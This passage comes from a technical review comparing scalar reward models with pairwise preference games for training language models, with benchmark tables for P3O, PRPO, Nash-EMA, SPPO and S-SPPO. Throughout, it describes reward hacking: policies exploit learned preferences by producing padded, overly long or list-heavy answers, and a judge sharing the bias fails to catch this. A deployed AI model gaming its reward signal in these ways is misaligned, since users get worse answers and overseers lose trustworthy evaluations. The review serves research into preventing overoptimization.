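| Gemma-2B | scalar | 95.0% | 40.8% | 81.2% | 74.2% |
| Gemma-2B | pairwise | 96.0% | 40.5% | 82.8% | 80.7% |
| LLaMA3-8B | scalar | 99.4% | 65.0% | 87.7% | 87.8% |
| LLaMA3-8B | pairwise | 98.9% | 65.2% | 89.5% | 94.8% |

As with LLaMA3-8B, the smaller pairwise model clearly leads only on reasoning. The training data contained little mathematics or code, so Ye and colleagues suggest that pairwise models may generalize better. They used more than 2,000 GPU hours to tune the data and settings for the scalar model, then mostly reused them for the pairwise model, which if anything put the pairwise model at a disadvantage.

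The pairwise model's lead on reasoning probably has little to do with cyclic preferences. A correct solution should beat an incorrect one whatever the alternatives are, and a scalar reward can represent that. The advantage may come from processing both solutions together, or from the training format. Ye and colleagues trained the pairwise model to follow an instruction and answer "A" or "B", which may suit a language model better than producing a score.

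Pairwise models can also be less accurate. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, give an example in which preferences really do follow a score, with P(a, b) = 1/2 + r(a) − r(b). There are K responses, and people label every pair n times. A learner can estimate each pair's win rate from that pair's n labels alone, or it can estimate each response's score from all the comparisons that involve it. With probability at least 1 − δ, the largest error in any win rate is at most

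- √(log(K(K − 1)/δ) / (2n)) for the pairwise estimates;
- √(2(K − 1) · log(2K/δ) / (nK²)) for the score-based ones.

With 100 responses, 100 labels per pair and a 5% risk of failure, these bounds are 0.25 and 0.04. The ratio grows roughly like √K, so an optimizer may find larger errors to exploit in the pairwise estimates. The example treats every pair as a separate problem, but a neural network generalizes across pairs. And if preferences are cyclic, no amount of data can make a scalar model accurate.

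*RewardBench 2* (2025), the successor to the benchmark that Ye and colleagues used, takes the scalar Bradley–Terry model as its standard formulation and also tests models by their accuracy. Accuracy on a fixed list of pairs predicts overoptimization only roughly, because a policy in training produces new responses and favors those the model scores too highly. Average accuracy can also hide types of prompts on which a model does badly. Both Gemma models were right less than half the time on hard chat prompts, so optimizing against either could make the policy worse on such prompts.

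### What an equilibrium can correct

Even with the same learned preferences, an equilibrium policy can avoid some mistakes that a reward maximizer makes. Suppose a prompt has a good answer, a mediocre one and a padded one. People prefer the good answer to the mediocre one 70% of the time, the good answer to the padded one 90% of the time, and the mediocre answer to the padded one 80% of the time. The preference model gets the first two figures right but predicts that people prefer the padded answer to the mediocre one 95% of the time.

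If the reference policy gives the mediocre answer 80% of the time and the good and padded answers 10% each, the padded answer has a predicted win rate of 82% against it, and the good answer has 70%. A policy that maximizes this win rate will always give the padded answer, as will one that maximizes a Bradley–Terry reward fitted to the same predictions on pairs from the reference policy. But the equilibrium of the game without KL terms always gives the good answer, because the model correctly predicts that the good answer beats the padded one.

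The equilibrium relies on that one accurate comparison. If the model also predicts that the padded answer beats the good one 60% of the time, the padded answer appears to beat every other answer, so the equilibrium policy always gives it. A general bias toward long answers produces errors like this because it affects every comparison between a long answer and a short one.

The game also does better in the S/T/U example, because no score can fit preferences in which S and T tie with each other but do very differently against U. A Bradley–Terry reward ranks S and T almost entirely by their 10,000 comparisons with each other, since the single comparison of T with U barely affects the fit. It therefore ranks T first in about half of all datasets, whereas the plug-in game makes this mistake in only about 10%.

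In general, though, the equilibrium of a wrong preference model inherits the model's errors. Horwitz and colleagues bound how far it can move. For the ordinary KL-regularized game, their result implies

KL(π\*‖π̂) ≤ (E/β)²,

where π\* and π̂ are the equilibria under the true and learned preferences, E is the largest error in any predicted win rate, and β is the KL weight when payoffs are win probabilities. If E is 0.05 and β is 0.1, the divergence is at most 0.25. At the weight of 10⁻⁵ that Gupta and colleagues used for P3O, the bound is 25 million and therefore useless. A KL-regularized reward maximizer satisfies a bound of the same form, with E as the largest error in the reward, so this argument gives the game no advantage.

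### Five methods on two tasks

Gupta and colleagues compared five ways of training a language model: P3O, its reward-based version PRPO, DPO, REINFORCE, and Nash-EMA. REINFORCE generates new responses and takes gradient steps toward those with a high learned reward. Nash-EMA, from Munos and colleagues, resembles P3O without the adversary. The policy plays against a moving average of its past versions, but the preference model stays fixed.

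The first task was to summarize Reddit posts. The policy had 770 million parameters, and the reward and preference models had 3 billion, because making the models that evaluate responses larger than the policy is a common defense against overoptimization. The second task was to give helpful replies in Anthropic's dialogue dataset, and the policy, reward and preference models were all 8-billion-parameter PaLM models. Gemini 1.5 Flash compared each policy's responses with those of the starting model, judging every pair in both orders.

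Gupta and colleagues chose each method's settings based on its results with this judge. On summarization, DPO did best with a KL weight of 1 and REINFORCE with a weight of 0.1. With weights of 0.01 and 0.001, REINFORCE clearly overoptimized, as its win rate stayed near 100% under its own reward model but fell steadily under Gemini's judgments. P3O and PRPO used almost no KL penalty on either task, but the researchers had to tune the penalty that keeps the adversary near the original preference or reward model.

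Even with their best settings, DPO, REINFORCE and Nash-EMA scored lower than P3O and PRPO on summarization, and DPO got worse with longer training. The three lower-scoring methods also produced summaries considerably longer than those in the dataset. P3O's and PRPO's summaries settled at about the average length of the summaries people preferred.

On helpfulness, P3O and PRPO beat every baseline in direct comparisons except Nash-EMA, which scored about as well as they did. But replies from Nash-EMA and REINFORCE were 40–50% longer than those from P3O and PRPO. REINFORCE formatted nearly every reply as a list and Nash-EMA more than half, while P3O and PRPO stayed closer to the dataset. When Gupta and colleagues asked Gemini to favor replies that were helpful but not overly verbose, P3O and PRPO did much better against Nash-EMA.

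These comparisons bear on different claims:

| Methods | Main difference | Result |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE and Nash-EMA | Nash-EMA uses pairwise preferences and self-play | both produced long answers; Nash-EMA used fewer lists |
| Nash-EMA and P3O | P3O adds an adversary and has a weaker KL penalty | P3O avoided long, list-heavy answers |
| PRPO and P3O | P3O uses pairwise preferences | both avoided long answers; P3O scored higher |

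Comparing Nash-EMA with P3O gives the best evidence that pessimism matters more than the game. Both methods use a pairwise model and a moving average as the opponent, but only P3O, which also has an adversary, avoided the usual signs of overoptimization. PRPO avoided them with a scalar reward, so a pairwise model isn't necessary. P3O's higher scores suggest that a pairwise model can still help once there is some protection against its errors.

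One weakness of this evidence is that Gupta and colleagues told the judge of the summaries that it "prefers very short and high quality summaries", which penalizes the excess length that P3O and PRPO avoid. Short summaries can also omit important details. In one of the paper's examples, a woman who had a baby a year ago asks why her pelvis and knees hurt when she runs. Nash-EMA's summary mentions the baby, but P3O's and PRPO's don't. REINFORCE's summary makes a worse mistake, stating that she has been jogging for the past year and a half when she has hardly run in that time. Gupta and colleagues chose these examples by hand, so the examples don't show how common such mistakes were.

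It is also unclear whether pessimism let the policies move far from the reference safely or just kept them close to it. The paper contradicts itself on whether P3O and PRPO ended up with a larger KL divergence than REINFORCE on summarization. Responses were also capped at 128 tokens, so the experiment can't show how much further any method would have moved without the cap.

### When the judge shares the bias

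Nash-EMA's high helpfulness score shows that overoptimization can go undetected when the judge shares a bias with the preference model used in training. Gupta and colleagues attribute the score to a preference for longer replies in both Gemini, the judge, and the preference model.

Suppose people prefer a concise reply to a long one 60% of the time, but the training model and the judge both overestimate the long reply's chance of winning by 15 percentage points. Both then predict that the long reply wins 55% of the time, although people prefer it only 40% of the time. Training moves the policy toward long replies, and the judge scores the change as an improvement. Collecting ten times as many judgments would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the 15-point error.

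A much larger judge doesn't necessarily solve this problem, because it may have learned the same bias from similar data. Changing the judge's instructions helped here because Gupta and colleagues already knew what to look for. A bias that nobody had thought of could have gone undetected under both sets of instructions.

### Tests with a simulated truth

A simulation can avoid a biased judge by treating one model's preferences as the truth. Ye and colleagues did this with their LLaMA3-8B preference model, which supplied all the training labels and judged the results. IPO, trained on fixed comparisons, won 59% of its contests with DPO. When GPT-4 judged the same models on AlpacaEval 2, they scored almost the same.

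IPO doesn't assume Bradley–Terry preferences, so its advantage under the simulated truth could come from representing preferences better. IPO looks for the best response to a fixed reference policy and has no adapting opponent, so its advantage isn't evidence that an equilibrium is harder to exploit. Ye and colleagues also tried three KL weights for IPO but only one for DPO, and they divided IPO's log-probabilities by response length because training usually failed to converge otherwise.

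The test may also not have weakened the KL penalty enough to produce overoptimization. IPO's true win rate against the starting model was 71.0% at a KL weight of 1, 79.5% at 0.5 and 87.9% at 0.1, so it was still rising at the weakest penalty tested.

Formenti and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the simulated truth to study where preference models go wrong. They trained five small pairwise models on its labels, each using about 10,000 comparisons from a different set of prompts. On 37,614 new comparisons, the five models' average prediction picked the wrong response 24.3% of the time. Accuracy fell from 92.0% in the tenth of comparisons where the models disagreed least to 59.4% in the tenth where they disagreed most.

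This gives some support to pessimism based on disagreement between models, but the tenth of comparisons with the most disagreement contained only about a sixth of the errors. A learner that was cautious only about those comparisons would still trust the models on most of their errors.

The researchers then trained two language models in a *Stackelberg game*, where one player moves first and the other sees that move before responding. The leader answers a prompt, and the follower writes a second answer. The follower is trained to make the five preference models disagree as much as possible about which answer is better, while the leader is trained to give answers that leave little room for disagreement. Both objectives include a KL penalty. The game is meant to find comparisons that people should label next, so it trains the follower to cause the kind of disagreement that an overoptimized policy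 causes as a side effect.

After training, 33.7% of the pairs that the two models produced exceeded a disagreement threshold that only 10% had exceeded before. Pairs that exceeded the threshold and that the preference models misjudged rose from 4.4% to 9.6% of all pairs. But the overall error rate fell from 34.3% to 19.4%, so the game concentrated errors in high-disagreement pairs, where they could be detected.

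Formenti and colleagues also compared the leader with a model trained by Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) against one of the five preference models. The leader won 54.9% of the time on 500 new prompts, although its training never rewarded it for being preferred. A model trained on preferences in a Stackelberg game had almost the same win rate against the NLHF model (54.9%) and nearly tied with the leader.

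The leading model trained for 500 steps and could write answers of up to 1,500 tokens, while the NLHF model trained for 63 steps and could write up to 512. Because of these differences, the comparison doesn't establish that avoiding disputed answers works better than winning the learned game. It didn't include a reward maximizer. It also left out the untrained starting model, so it doesn't show whether NLHF made that model better or worse.

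Another of their tests supports the idea that an adapting opponent limits exploitation. They trained a second follower against a fixed leader, then gave both followers 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit. The follower trained against an adapting leader met all the requirements on 35.1% of prompts, compared with 28.3% for the other. The fixed leader may have let the second follower find ways to cause disagreement while ignoring the user's request. However, both followers were trained to produce disagreement, and a policy trained to win preferences might behave differently.

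### Overconfident preferences in self-play

Self-play can go wrong even when the preference model usually picks the right response, because many algorithms also rely on the size of the predicted win rate. *S-SPPO* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem in SPPO, a self-play method that makes each response more or less likely according to its estimated win rate against the current policy. The preference model, PairRM, often predicted a near-certain win for one of two responses that meant almost the same thing. SPPO then made large changes to the policy because of trivial differences between responses.

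Their method, S-SPPO, moves each predicted win rate toward 50% when the two responses are similar. If S is a similarity score between 0 and 1 from a separate text model, the corrected rate is

1/2 + (1 − S) · (P − 1/2).

A predicted win rate of 95% becomes 54.5% when the similarity S is 0.9. Since S is the same in either order, the corrected rates for a against b and b against a still add up to 1, so a single policy can still play against itself. The method also discourages the model from giving the preferred and rejected responses nearly identical internal representations.

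The correction assumes that similar responses are about equally good. This can fail badly in mathematics, where two solutions may differ only in the final number.

Chen and colleagues trained Mistral-7B for three rounds. DPO and IPO used the same pipeline as SPPO for generating and labeling responses and differed from it only in the training loss. The table gives length-corrected win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4 as the judge:

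| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 23.8% | 24.2% | 22.3% |
| IPO | 23.8% | 21.1% | 20.1% |
| SPPO | 24.8% | 26.9% | 28.5% |
| S-SPPO | 24.3% | 28.2% | 30.8% |

SPPO kept improving while DPO and IPO got worse, but this may have more to do with SPPO's training targets than with the kind of preferences it can represent. SPPO uses estimated win rates as targets, while DPO and IPO only use which response won. Like SPPO, IPO avoids the Bradley–Terry assumption, yet it declined more than DPO.

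Over three rounds with Llama-3-8B, SPPO's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 31.7% to 38.8%, but its scores fell from 31.0 to 29.8 on Arena-Hard and from 8.01 to 7.93 on MT-Bench, which tests two-turn conversations. S-SPPO improved over the rounds on all three tests, reaching 41.0%, 31.5 and 8.22. Chen and colleagues call SPPO's decline on Arena-Hard a severe collapse, which seems too strong for 1.2 points, especially as SPPO improved steadily on the same test with Mistral-7B.

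Length complicates this comparison too. S-SPPO's final Llama-3 model wrote answers about 11% longer than SPPO's, and its advantage on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 6.7 points to 2.2 after adjusting for length. S-SPPO's correction to the win rates may have made training more stable, but it did not stop answers from getting longer.

### Games that give more weight to bad outcomes

An average win rate can hide how badly a response does against some opponents. Suppose one response wins 60% of the time against every opponent, while another always beats 60% of opponents and always loses to the rest. Both average 60%, so an ordinary preference game scores them equally. Horwitz and colleagues change the payoff so that the first response scores higher.

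One of their measures, *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), averages only the worst outcomes. At a level of 25%, it averages the worst quarter, so the first response scores 0.6 and the second scores 0. Another measure, entropic risk, is a soft minimum like the one in P3O's derivation. Under both measures, adding a constant to every payoff adds the same constant to the score. Horwitz and colleagues use this property to show that one policy playing itself can still find the equilibrium when both players measure risk the same way.

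This kind of caution differs from pessimism about the data because a risk-sensitive player assumes that the learned preferences are correct and guards against a bad opponent. If the preference model confidently predicts that long answers beat everything, a risk-sensitive policy will give long answers. Horwitz and colleagues prove that a policy learned from offline data approaches the risk-sensitive equilibrium at a rate of 1/n. But their bound has no coverage coefficient, so it must rely on an assumption about how the data are sampled, because the two-world example rules out such a guarantee for arbitrary datasets.

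They tested the approach on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with labels for both helpfulness and harm. A policy won a comparison only if a language-model judge preferred its response and a separate model rated that response as safer. The opponents were five versions of the starting model with different amounts of randomness and three models from other families. The table shows the average win rate on the worst eighth of 100 prompts in each of four groups:

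| Training objective | Random prompts | Helpfulness and safety conflict | Severe harm | Mild harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| average win rate | 27.1% | 33.8% | 57.2% | 50.8% |
| entropic risk, level 5 | 30.8% | 37.1% | 54.8% | 48.8% |
| entropic risk, level 10 | 37.1% | 40.3% | 60.9% | 53.6% |
| CVaR, worst 25% | 36.8% | 37.2% | 56.5% | 49.4% |
| CVaR, worst 12.5% | 30.8% | 34.2% | 56.8% | 48.6% |

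Entropic risk at level 10 improved the worst results in every group, but the other three settings improved them in only two groups. The worst eighth of 100 prompts is 12 or 13 prompts, and most of these figures have margins of error between 5 and 12 points. The ordinary game did far better than the starting model, which won only 2.5% of the time on its worst random prompts. The comparison did not include a reward maximizer, so it shows that the choice of payoff within a game may matter, but not that a game is safer than reward maximization.

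### An experiment that would separate the claims

None of these experiments changes one factor at a time. The five methods that Gupta and colleagues compared fill only half of the possible combinations:

| Preference model | What the policy does | Without pessimism | With pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| scalar | maximizes against a fixed target | REINFORCE, DPO | not tested with newly generated responses |
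| scalar | plays against itself | not tested | PRPO |
| pairwise | maximizes against a fixed target | not tested | not tested |
| pairwise | plays against itself | Nash-EMA | P3O |

(Gupta and colleagues also ran a pessimistic version of DPO, but like DPO it trains only on the fixed responses.)

A better experiment would run all eight combinations with the same starting policy, dataset and amount of training. For a pairwise model, the fixed target would be a high win rate against the reference policy. One large model would simulate the true preferences, label the dataset and judge the final policies. Researchers should repeat the experiment with true preferences that follow a scalar reward and with cyclic ones, because a benefit that appears only with cyclic preferences can't be expected where people's preferences are nearly transitive.

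The researchers could separate accuracy from the other factors by varying the amount of training data until a scalar model and a pairwise model made equally many mistakes on new comparisons. If the pairwise model's advantage then disappeared, accuracy would be the likely explanation. They should measure mistakes both on responses like those in the dataset and on responses from partly trained policies, since a model can do well on one and badly on the other.

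Each method also needs a range of KL weights, including some small enough to cause overoptimization. The main result would be two curves for each run, plotting win rate over training under the learned preferences and under the simulated truth. If equilibria are harder to exploit, the true win rate should peak later under self-play than under maximization with the same pairwise model. If pessimism provides the protection, adding it should keep the two curves close in all four rows of the table, and self-play without it should do little to stop them from separating.

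Testing the claim about equilibria would require training a new opponent against each final policy, using the simulated truth as the opponent's payoff, and comparing how often those opponents win. Win rates against the starting model aren't enough, because a policy can beat a weak opponent and still be easy to defeat. The new opponents' win rates would give only a lower bound on how exploitable each policy is, since a stronger opponent might exist. All the opponents should therefore get the same amount of training.
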